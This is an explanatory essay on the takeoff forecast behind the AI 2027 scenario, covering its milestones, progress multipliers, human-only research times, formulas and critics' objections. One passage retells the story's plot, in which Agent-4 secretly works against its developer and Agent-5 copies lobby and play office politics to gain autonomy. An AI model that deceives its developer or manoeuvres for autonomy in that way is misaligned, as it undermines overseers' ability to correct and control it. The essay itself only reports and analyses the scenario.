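# How AI 2027 models the step from automated coding to superintelligence

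## What does AI 2027 say happens once coding is automated?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop from mid-2025 until the 2030s. In it, AI systems at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over the company's programming in early 2027 and then its research. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

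*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of five supplements that explain the forecasts behind AI 2027, estimates how long it would take to get from an AI that outperforms the best human coder to one that outperforms everyone at everything. Its median estimate is about one year, with wide error margins.

The story is only partly based on the takeoff forecast. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the forecast helped the team place the milestones relative to one another. Otherwise, it mainly served to explain reasoning the team already had, partly because making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The story therefore illustrates the forecast but adds no separate evidence for it.

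### Why the forecast leaves out hardware

A developer can make AI more capable by using more computing power, or "compute", to train or run it, or by improving the software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn a given amount of compute into ability. Software improvements include both modest efficiency gains and changes of paradigm, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. AI 2027 attributes roughly half of current AI progress to compute and half to software.

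Kokotajlo and Lifland model only software improvements, because these feed back into AI research faster than hardware improvements do. A company that finds a better training algorithm can use it almost immediately to train a better AI, which can then help find the next algorithm. A better chip has to be mass-produced before it is useful, and that takes a long time with current methods. They hold training compute at the level available when coding is automated and ask how much AI could improve from there through better software.

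In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that if software progress is enough to reach superintelligence, it arrives in a data centre while the world outside looks much the same. The time it takes to build a factory or change a regulation then has little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

Real companies would keep buying chips, but the authors list growth in compute among the things they had no time to model. They think some growth in compute would make a fast takeoff more likely. People disagree more about whether researchers with a fixed supply of chips could run enough experiments to keep up the pace.

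### The four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). A company has reached it when 5% of its compute is enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and those agents on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder. These tasks include implementing experiments for AI research, but not thinking of experiments or deciding which to run first. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to run, so the agents need not write or think at 30 times human speed. They must also be varied enough to match other top coders whose skills complement those of the best one. AI 2027 uses the 5% figure because it projects that companies will use that share of their compute for AI research assistants at about that time.

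This is a high bar and easy to misread. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan first took it to mean an AI that needs its advantage in speed and numbers just to match the existing staff. Lifland corrected him, saying that the company should be indifferent between its SC and a workforce made up of 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times faster and without AI tools. The written definition is stricter still, because it compares the agents with the best coder rather than the average one. AI 2027 estimates about 50,000 such agents for OpenBrain, which implies a human research staff of about 1,700.

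The next stage is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), for which the same speed and numbers apply to the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Besides coding, that job mainly requires "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. Coding is part of research, so an SAR cannot come before an SC, but AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one.

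The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same requirements for speed and numbers but a higher one for quality. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one at the same company. AI 2027 measures the lead in doublings of the value of a researcher's work, so doubling the lead squares the ratio. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), an SIAR's would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings).

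The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies a similar standard to every cognitive task. The AI is compared with the best human professional in each field, and its lead is measured against the gap between that person and the field's median professional, whereas the SIAR definition uses only the gap within one company's staff.

A company could try to test for the first two milestones by comparing its AI with its own employees. The last two are harder to test for because no human performs at those levels.

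### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to express how much each of these systems would speed up research. It is the speed of software improvement with AI help divided by the speed without it. If one week of work with a system yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without any post-2024 AI, the multiplier is 5.

To keep the comparison fair, AI 2027 doesn't let either side add a significant amount of compute. The side without AI may still use AIs in fixed roles, such as subjects of experiments or a source of training data, because the multiplier is meant to capture only help with the kind of work human researchers do now. AI 2027 also ties the side without AI to a projected workforce at OpenBrain, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier just by firing people.

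The multiplier covers the entire research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that codes 30 times faster than the best human does not make research 30 times faster.

The multiplier is also a relative speed, so a high one brings discoveries sooner but doesn't increase the number there are to make. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a certain quality has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years, the AIs would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

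### The forecast in numbers

For each milestone, AI 2027 estimates a multiplier and a "human-only time", which is how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with fixed compute and without using the AI they had just built.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (80% interval) | Forecast date (80% interval) | Date in the story's race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
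| SC | 5 | 15% chance of 0 years; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | none | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

AI 2027's central estimates imply that getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take 118 years if humans did the research without AI. The model shortens this to about thirteen months by applying a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which rises along the way. AI 2027 bases the multipliers on surveys of AI researchers and its authors' own estimates.

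Every date in the table assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland took that month from the story, and the takeoff forecast is not evidence for or against it. In notes added to the scenario in late 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AI of roughly human generality, that their medians were somewhat later, and that Lifland's median for the SC had been 2030. A reader who expects the SC in 2032 can't just move the whole table back five years. Lifland explained on AXRP that early automation of coding would be a sign that AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to advance, so the later steps should also be short. By the same reasoning, a late SC points to a slower takeoff.

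The story also reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) earlier than the forecast does. It has ASI arriving in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder (SC), while the forecast's median is April 2028. Both put the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in November 2027, so the whole difference comes from the step between SIAR and ASI. The authors kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's sequence of events, and they consider the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. The AI Futures Project's *Research*, the overview page that introduces the supplements, gives 2028 as the year for general superintelligence.

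The intervals matter more than a difference of four months. The 80% interval for ASI leaves out the slowest tenth of outcomes and still extends beyond 2100, so in at least one in ten simulated runs, better software alone does not produce superintelligence this century. "About a year" is the middle of a distribution that stretches from three months to many decades. AI 2027 also consulted four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected slower progress on the early steps. Their combined estimate for the SAR was October 2027, three months later than AI 2027's own.

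### What the AI workforce does in the story

OpenBrain's AIs are already speeding up its research before the SC arrives. In early 2026, a system named Agent-1 raises the multiplier to 1.5. By January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, can triple the pace. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Each human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

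Agent-3, the SC, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder sped up 30 times. The multiplier is 4, slightly below the supplement's 5. In a footnote to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call this an "uncertain best guess" and add that overall AI progress only doubles, because the half that comes from added compute does not speed up. The human engineers stay on to manage the copies. Research taste has been hard to train because feedback on research decisions comes late and there is little data to learn from. Agent-3's coding ability helps with this too, because OpenBrain can now quickly build training environments for the missing skills. In one kind of environment, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips and a set of research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is.

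By June the multiplier is 10. About 250,000 copies write, test and release code on 6% of OpenBrain's compute, while another 25% goes to experiments. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, but the best researchers still help through their taste and planning. Research would slow by half if all the humans left.

The milestone table puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, when the multiplier is 25, and the story introduces it in September as Agent-4. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The multiplier climbs to 50, though even in the story a shortage of compute for experiments keeps it well below what it would otherwise be.

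OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The story splits into two endings at this decision. The table's last column comes from the race ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

Agent-4 then works out how its own neural network operates and rewrites much of it as something closer to ordinary code. The result is Agent-5, the SIAR of November 2027. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies that share a memory. The copies move beyond research into office politics and lobbying, and win more autonomy. In December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day.

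The milestone table also records ASI in that month, although no new system appears. The narrative barely explains how an AI that excels at AI research comes to excel at everything else. It says only, in November, that Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to surpass top experts in other domains, and it doesn't describe Agent-5 as far beyond the greatest human minds in every field until the chapter on 2028. The forecast puts the human-only time for this step at anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years.

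## How does the model fit a century of research into a year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert human-only time into calendar time by dividing it by the progress multiplier. Human-only time is how long the research would take people who can study and improve the superhuman coder (SC) they have just built, but who work without its help and with fixed compute and staff. At five times the normal pace, four years of this research take a little under ten months, or less if the pace rises along the way.

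The forecast divides the years people would need to do the remaining research by the speedup from AI. Lifland argued on AXRP that the estimated years already account for research tending to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, because the people start from the same AI as the company in the forecast and have the same problems left to solve. The multiplier compares AI with people at that same point, so if AI makes the work go five times as fast, the company solves those problems in a fifth of the time.

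The team did make this mistake in its companion forecast of when the SC would arrive. That forecast treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the speedup lasted, as though new ideas never became harder to find. The team acknowledged the error in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces its rebuilt model. The takeoff calculation avoids this error, but it needs a believable estimate of how many years the research would take humans alone.

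### What an excellent coder might still lack

A superhuman coder (SC) codes better than anyone at the company but may still be poor at choosing experiments. The time people would need to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on why it falls short. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases.

| What the SC needs to become an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
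| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that use no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that use much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

AI 2027 includes the first case because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. The best-known example is Moravec's paradox, that many tasks people do without effort have been harder to automate than tasks they find difficult. Coding might be the last research skill that AI masters, or training in coding might carry over to the rest of research. Great engineers and great scientists may also differ mainly in what they know, and share the more general skills of making plans and noticing when they are stuck.

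In the second case, the SC has never practised research. Engineers would build environments where it could practise, for instance by managing a team of SCs that has to replicate a published paper or improve on the best existing result. They could also ask it to predict the results of experiments, or train it on data that ends six months ago and have it guess which recent ideas became breakthroughs.

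Some of these exercises are hard to mark because nobody has a reliable way to score research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this could be a serious obstacle, but argue that the company must have dealt with a similar problem to get an SC, since no simple test shows whether code is secure, clean and faithful to what a scientist wanted. If the same methods work again with small changes, people could design, build and test the new environments in one to four years.

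In the third case, the training also needs more computing power than the researchers have. An SC might learn from medium-sized coding projects that last months in subjective time, while an SAR might need to practise running large research projects that last years, with bigger teams of agents. The thought experiment rules out extra computing power, so the researchers have to improve their algorithms until the training fits on their existing chips.

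In the last case, better environments are not enough. Training on huge numbers of examples may be enough for a research engineer, but a scientist has to learn from very few, which the SC's architecture and learning algorithm may not allow. Or judging whether a study has advanced its field may be so different from checking code against tests that researchers need to invent new methods. The authors guess that this would take years but not decades. They cite game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to progress from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero.

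AI 2027 gives another reason to expect short times, which is that most obstacles that could prevent a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would also have prevented the superhuman coder (SC) that the forecast assumes for March of that year. That makes sense for obstacles that affect both, but it doesn't help much in the fourth case, where the obstacle is by definition something that research requires and coding doesn't.

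To simulate the step, Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the 15% chance of zero years and replace the other three cases with a single lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it extends much further above its median than below it. Its median is 4 years and its 80% interval is 1.5 to 10 years. Combining the three cases directly, with a lognormal for each, gives almost the same median but an interval of roughly 1.4 to 13 years, so the simplification gives slightly less weight to long durations. Including the 15% chance of zero lowers the median to about 3.4 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay on the forecast, uses this figure for the step.

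AI 2027 is also inconsistent about the slow end of this distribution. It first puts the 90th percentile at 10 years, but later in the forecast puts it at 20. The simulated results fit the 10-year figure.

These weights and durations come from judgement, apart from the comparison with game-playing AI. Lifland said on AXRP that the human-only years are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. For the multipliers, the team could at least survey researchers about situations close to their own work. Kokotajlo had some ideas for the human-only years, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from them to the later milestones.

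### Going beyond the best human researcher

Thinking through cases is harder for the next step, from an SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), because nobody has experience of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare it with an earlier step, from an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher to an SAR. They define the SIAR so that the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, measured in doublings of the value of a researcher's work.

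To estimate how much effort a jump in the value of an AI's work takes, AI 2027 assumes that this value grows by a fixed factor every time the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles. Tom Davidson made a very similar assumption in a 2023 report on AI takeoff. The assumption captures diminishing returns, because each doubling requires twice as much new work as the last. It also means that a jump twice as large needs twice as many doublings.

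The authors put the total at about 10 years of research when AI matches the median researcher, counting each year at the pace of 2025. They call this a quick estimate. Suppose people would need 5 more years to reach an SAR. The total would grow from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. For the jump to SIAR, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over, or 2.25:

15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 18.75 years

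If the first jump took 10 years, the total would double to 20 and then have to quadruple:

20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 years

More generally, if people need *x* years to get from an automated median researcher to an SAR, they need

(10 + *x*) × ((10 + *x*)/10)² − (10 + *x*)

years to get from the SAR to the SIAR. Doubling *x* from 5 to 10 more than triples the answer, because the first term grows with the cube of the total.

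AI 2027 estimates *x* at 5 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380. The wide range for this step therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about *x*, which the formula magnifies. The simulation keeps the initial 10 years fixed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the 5 years by adding a little to the 4 years between SC and SAR. They expect the SC to choose experiments about as well as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain researcher, with its exceptional coding partly making up for that. An AI as valuable as the median researcher would therefore appear up to three months before the SC. They convert those months into as much as three human-only years, but at five times the human pace, three months of progress equal only 15 months of human work. The error probably matters little, since they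 add only one year.

AI 2027 acknowledges that the lognormal distribution may be a poor fit for the weaker end of OpenBrain's research staff. A company tries not to hire anyone below a certain standard, so its weakest researchers are probably closer to the median than its best ones are. This matters little for the formula because it uses only the distance from the median to the top.

Each estimate in the forecast depends on the one before it. The forecast uses the 4 years for the first step to get 5 years for *x*, uses *x* to get 19 years for the second step, and uses the second step to get 95 years for the third, from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The three steps total 118 years, and most of that comes from extending one judgement about what a company's researchers could do in a few years.

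The simulation partly reflects this by giving *x* a correlation of 0.8 with the human-only time from SC to SAR, so runs with a slow first step usually have a slow second step.

### What the returns parameter measures

The fixed factor in the formula is known in this literature as the returns parameter, *r*. It is the number of times the value of AI research doubles for each doubling of total effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate it afterwards from their other estimates.

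Going from 10 years of research to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. The authors think the rise from median researcher to SAR over that period would make progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an *r* of about 4. If the same improvement took 10 more years instead of 5, total research would double from 10 years to 20, and *r* would be 2.3.

If *r* is 1, progress at fixed computing power keeps a constant exponential pace once AI does all the research. If *r* is higher, progress accelerates. With an *r* of 2, for example, doubling the total effort makes the AI work four times as fast. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long. With an *r* below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the acceleration would fade without more chips.

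A high *r* can't last forever, and AI 2027 expects it to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The formula keeps *r* constant only on the view that it would change little over a short period. Both jumps then depend on the same *r*, which cancels out, so AI 2027 can get 19 years from the ratio of their sizes without giving *r* a value.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 4 as their median value for *r*, but the later parts of their calculation imply lower values. Between SAR and SIAR, the multiplier rises tenfold while total effort grows from 15 years to about 34, which implies an *r* of about 2.8. Between SIAR and ASI, the multiplier rises eightfold while total effort grows from about 34 years to 129, which implies an *r* of about 1.6. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the old model used almost the same values, 2.77 and 1.56, at different points, and calls the original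 estimate crude.

The difference comes largely from the multipliers. For the *r* of 4, AI 2027 treats the gap between median and best researchers as a fivefold speedup. For the SIAR, it uses a smaller gap because it counts only research taste, not engineering. Progress in the takeoff forecast therefore accelerates strongly, though less than it would with an *r* of 4. At the two lower values of *r*, each doubling of the multiplier takes 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the one before.

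### Converting the work into calendar time

The multiplier rises during each step because the company uses improved AIs as it builds them, instead of waiting for a finished SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at each milestone and fill in the values between them, saying only that they do so "exponentially". This means equal amounts of progress raise the multiplier by equal factors. From SC to SAR, it grows from 5 to about 11 in the first half of the step and from 11 to 25 in the second. Linear growth would make it 15 at the halfway point.

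To get the calendar time, cut the step into many small pieces of work, divide each piece by the multiplier at that moment, and add up the results. If a step takes *H* human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the sum is

(*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first part, *H*/*a*, is how long the step would take if the multiplier never rose. The rest is the saving from its rise.

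Kokotajlo and Lifland don't publish this formula or the worked figures below, which come from applying it to their median inputs.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years if the multiplier stayed at its starting value | Calendar years as it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
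| Total | 118 | | 1.94 | 0.86 |

In the model, 118 years of human research take a little over ten months, an average of almost 140 times the human pace. If the multiplier stayed constant within each step instead of rising, the total would be about a year longer, but still under two years.

The first step, from SC to SAR, contains about 3% of the human-only work but takes nearly half of the calendar time. The last step, from SIAR to ASI, contains 80% of the work but takes less than a fifth of the time. At the medians, an extra year of human-only work in the first step therefore adds about five weeks to the takeoff, while an extra year in the last step adds less than a day.

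"Exponentially" could mean that the multiplier rises with the share of the work completed, as in the formula above, or with calendar time. The second reading would make every step shorter, because the company would spend less time at low multipliers. The published results fit the first reading. For SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland report a 90th percentile of 0.95 years, compared with 0.96 from the formula above and 0.78 from the alternative. For SIAR to ASI, they report a median of 0.16 years, while the alternative gives 0.11.

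In the published code for the companion forecast, the multiplier also rises with the share of the work completed. The team later found a bug in how that forecast estimated speedups between present-day AI and the SC, which is the period before takeoff. The close match with the published takeoff results gives no sign of a similar problem in the takeoff period.

AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 calendar years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is almost certainly a typing error, probably for 5.6. The formula converts the upper bound of 380 human-only years to just under 6 calendar years. That fits the forecast, in which the SIAR arrives by 2034 in nine out of ten runs, whereas 56 years would put the date in the 2080s.

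Three FutureSearch forecasters also gave estimates for this step. They expected it to require less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a combined median of 11.5 human-only years, but to take a full year of calendar time. That implies an average speedup of only about 11, compared with more than 60 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures. The 11 is approximate because medians of separate questions don't always fit together, but the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much AI would speed up research.

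### Why the simulation takes about a year

The simulation puts ASI in April 2028, thirteen months after the SC, while adding up the medians of the individual steps gives ten months. The simulation draws a different set of human-only times for each run and takes the median of the resulting dates, which is usually later than the date from adding up the medians.

If two independent tasks are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 months, the median for each is 2 months, and adding the medians gives 4. But the total exceeds 4 months whenever either task takes 6, which happens in five of the nine possible combinations, and the median total is 7 months. A slow task takes 4 months longer than the median, while a fast one saves only 1, and with more tasks it is more likely that at least one will be slow.

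On AXRP, Lifland described the same effect in his later forecasts. He gave median dates three years apart for an AI that can replace a company's coders and one that beats top experts at practically every cognitive task, but his median for the time between the two is only about 1.25 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* also adds up the human-only medians and gets well over a century, but it warns that the sum is probably not a valid median for the whole process.

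The 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR lowers the median length of the first step from 0.40 years to 0.34, or about four months. This is why the forecast has the SAR arriving in July 2027.

Almost all of the added time comes from the last step. In the median forecast, the SIAR arrives in November 2027, after eight months, which is about the sum of the first two steps' medians. The durations of those steps are strongly correlated, so long durations tend to occur in the same runs and delay the median less. The last step has a median of about two months, but its 80% interval runs from a few days to more than a century. Including it makes the median date five months later.

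## Where do the speedups of 5 and 25 times come from?

The step from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes almost half of the calendar time in the median takeoff, so the forecast depends heavily on the speedups assumed at its start and end. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the SC's speedup of 5 times by multiplying guesses about what a company could do with nearly unlimited coding. For the SAR's speedup of 25 times, they tried three methods, rejected one result as too high, and found that the other two almost agreed.

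### Why faster coding speeds up research by much less

AI research runs in a loop. A researcher chooses an experiment, an engineer codes it, the company's chips run it, and the team interprets the result and decides what to try next. An experiment usually involves training a model with a changed method and checking whether the model is better. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on AI 2027, researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which ones will work. They have to try them, and every trial uses scarce computing power.

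The big loop contains smaller ones. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of a typical month, most of the company's compute goes into one large training run and several teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week and does tiny runs in between to find bugs. The company tests the best ideas at larger scale and eventually uses them in the large run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments.

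Coding takes up much of people's time in this loop. Eight researchers in Owen's (2024) *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, while writing and debugging code took much longer, even for senior staff. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for Field, Douglas and Krueger's (2026) *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself. In the first stage, human oversight still limits the pace.

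Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC's speed, numbers and skill together make coding about 100 times faster. But each experiment still takes as long to run as before, and people still have to discuss the results and choose the next experiment.

If coding takes half of the time in the loop, making it 100 times faster makes the loop about twice as fast, and even instant coding could only double the loop's speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. For a 100-fold speedup in coding to produce a multiplier of 5 by itself, coding would have to take up about 81% of the loop. Second Thoughts similarly objects to the 5, arguing that engineers spend a lot of time on things other than writing code, and that a fivefold speedup would require automating much more than 80% of the work in AI research unless AI also helped in some other way.

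Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes the company keeps doing the same tasks. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the speed of research, even if coding took half of the time and got no faster. They are right, but their example relies on skill at choosing experiments, which an SC need not have. To justify a speedup of 5 times for the SC, they need to show how cheap, excellent coding would get more out of each hour of chip time.

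In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic who raised Amdahl's law against the scenario concedes that the original essay misread some of the milestones, particularly the SAR. The critic still finds the very high speedups hard to accept, but allows that this may be a failure of intuition.

Both sides agree that coding alone can produce only a limited speedup. On AXRP, Lifland said that a company with unlimited coding would still have limited compute for experiments and would be no better at choosing which ones to run. He recalled that in the team's later model, coding alone gives a speedup of at most about 15 times.

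### The guesses behind the superhuman coder's 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland list four ways an SC would speed up research besides writing code sooner, and one drawback. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports estimates for similar changes from five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had fully automated their company.

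| Factor | Kokotajlo and Lifland's speedup from an SC | Estimates from the five interviewees for a similar change |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 1.05; 1.2; little effect; about as much as removing bugs; 10 to 100 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.05; 1.15 to 1.2; more than removing bugs; 10; very large |
| Less waste (interviews: no bugs) | 1.2 to 2 | 1.05; 1.3; 1.5 to 2; 2 to 5; 2 to 5 |
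| Fancier experiments (interviews: better design) | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.15; 1.15; less than removing bugs; 2 to 4; 2 to 5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | not asked |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the interviewees were imagining AI that does all of the research, and most of their figures cover only the experimental part of a project. For each of the first three factors, though, the interviewees' answers range from below Kokotajlo and Lifland's lowest figure to above their highest. For fancier experiments, the lowest answers fall within Kokotajlo and Lifland's range and the highest are well above it.

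*Flexible prioritisation* means concentrating chips on the most valuable project. Companies usually spread them over several teams because a single team can't keep them all busy. Suppose the best team has 20% of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that giving it all of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would often sit idle, or do less important work, while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the team could go about five times as fast. The company gains less because its other teams have to wait, and it gains nothing if all its projects are equally valuable. Some interviewees thought that companies already use their chips about as well as they can.

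*Smaller experiments* save compute. Once coding no longer limits research, using fewer chips per experiment speeds it up, so every team would look for smaller versions of its tests. The company could also work more on projects that need few chips, such as complicated scaffolds, the software around a model that helps it use tools or work through long tasks. Small experiments probably have the most to gain from an SC, because Forethought's interviewees said that coding is usually the largest part of the work. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-4.

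SCs could reduce *waste* by checking for bugs before a run starts, watching it overnight, fixing some problems as they appear, and stopping it once the answer is clear. They could also make the code use the chips more efficiently. The interviewees expected smaller savings on the largest runs, because teams have already removed most of the bugs at smaller scales.

*Fancier experiments* would test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, which takes extra code. *Lack of diversity*, by contrast, would reduce the speedup. The SCs are copies of one another and may share blind spots, whereas a human engineer can ask a colleague for a fresh look.

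Kokotajlo and Lifland combined these ranges in Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. Multiplying the midpoints gives the same result, if the midpoint of each range is the square root of the product of its ends:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

Their 90% interval is 3.4 to 10. An interval that narrow requires the five factors to vary independently, so that a low value for one tends to offset a high value for another. The result would be 1.9 if all five were at the bottom of their ranges and 18 if all were at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their uncertainty is wider than the interval, but the takeoff simulation uses a multiplier of 5 for the SC in every run.

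AI 2027 settles on 5 after considering what the list leaves out. An SC would help somewhat with choosing experiments, and it could build richer training environments that make models smarter without any new scientific insight. Both would raise the figure. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected, which would lower it. AI 2027 also notes that the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the SAR.

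### The estimate of 417 that the authors rejected

An SAR takes over the whole loop, including choosing and interpreting experiments. To estimate the effect on research, Kokotajlo and Lifland first added seven factors to the SC's list. Further gains from prioritisation, small experiments, and debugging experiments and stopping them early each contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3. Still more elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Better research taste contributes a factor of 2 to 8 because many AIs think about each decision, and another 1.5 to 5 because they think better. The penalty for lack of diversity is now larger, a factor of 0.3 to 1, presumably because shared blind spots do more harm when the AIs also decide what to study.

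The midpoints of these factors multiply to about 74. Combined with the superhuman coder's own speedup, they give a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this multiplier "feels too high" and set it aside.

Multiplying a long list of factors can easily give too large a result because the factors overlap. For example, stopping an experiment halfway saves half the compute it would have used, which is less if the AI has already shrunk the experiment. Similarly, when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the interviewees' separate factors, the average was 14, compared with 5 when the interviewees estimated the overall pace directly. Some of that gap is expected because most of the separate factors cover only experiments.

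If the breakdown exaggerates the SAR's effect, it may exaggerate the SC's too. Reducing the SAR's speedup from 417 to the final 25 removes almost half of its doublings. Removing the same share from the SC's 5.8 would leave about 2.6. That correction is probably too big, because the SC's list is shorter and has less room for overlap. But Kokotajlo and Lifland have no second method for the SC, so the 5 has less support than the 25.

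### The chain of hypotheticals that gives 26

In their next method, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a simple change to a human company, then adjust the scenario step by step until it resembles a company with SARs. First, they replace every employee with a digital copy that works 30 times faster. The company has the same chips as before, so each copy has only a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of its own working time. To estimate how much this matters, they use two informal polls.

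On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% expected it to go less than 1.2 times as fast, and 37% expected more than twice as fast. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end. On Slack, a small group of AI safety researchers answered the same question, and their median was 1.18 times. They also estimated their speed with a tenth of their compute, and the median was 60% of their current speed.

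The method needs an answer to the question about losing compute, and only the Slack group gave one. The five replies contained six values, because one person gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical research. The values ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this group needed less compute for its work than the Twitter group, and that researchers at the leading companies might need more than either. They therefore guessed that the leading companies' researchers would go only 40% as fast with a tenth of the compute.

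Lowering the figure makes sense, but the polls don't show by how much, and the choice matters a lot. If each tenfold cut in compute reduces speed by the same proportion, the 30-times-faster company would progress 14 times as fast using the poll's 60%, just under 8 times as fast using 40%, and less than 3 times as fast using the lowest reply, 20%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own result at this point is 7, because of a small arithmetic error. A thirtyfold cut is about 1.48 tenfold cuts, so research should go at

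0.4^(log 30 / log 10) ≈ 0.26

of its normal speed per hour of working time. They give the same formula but print 0.22, which would be right for a cut of about 45 times. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they round to 7, while thirty times 0.26 is 7.8.

They also disagree about how to allow for AIs that work around the clock. An AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person may effectively be 60 or 100 times faster, because people need sleep. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo would keep it, because extra hours are worth less than faster thinking and the polls covered only a tenfold cut.

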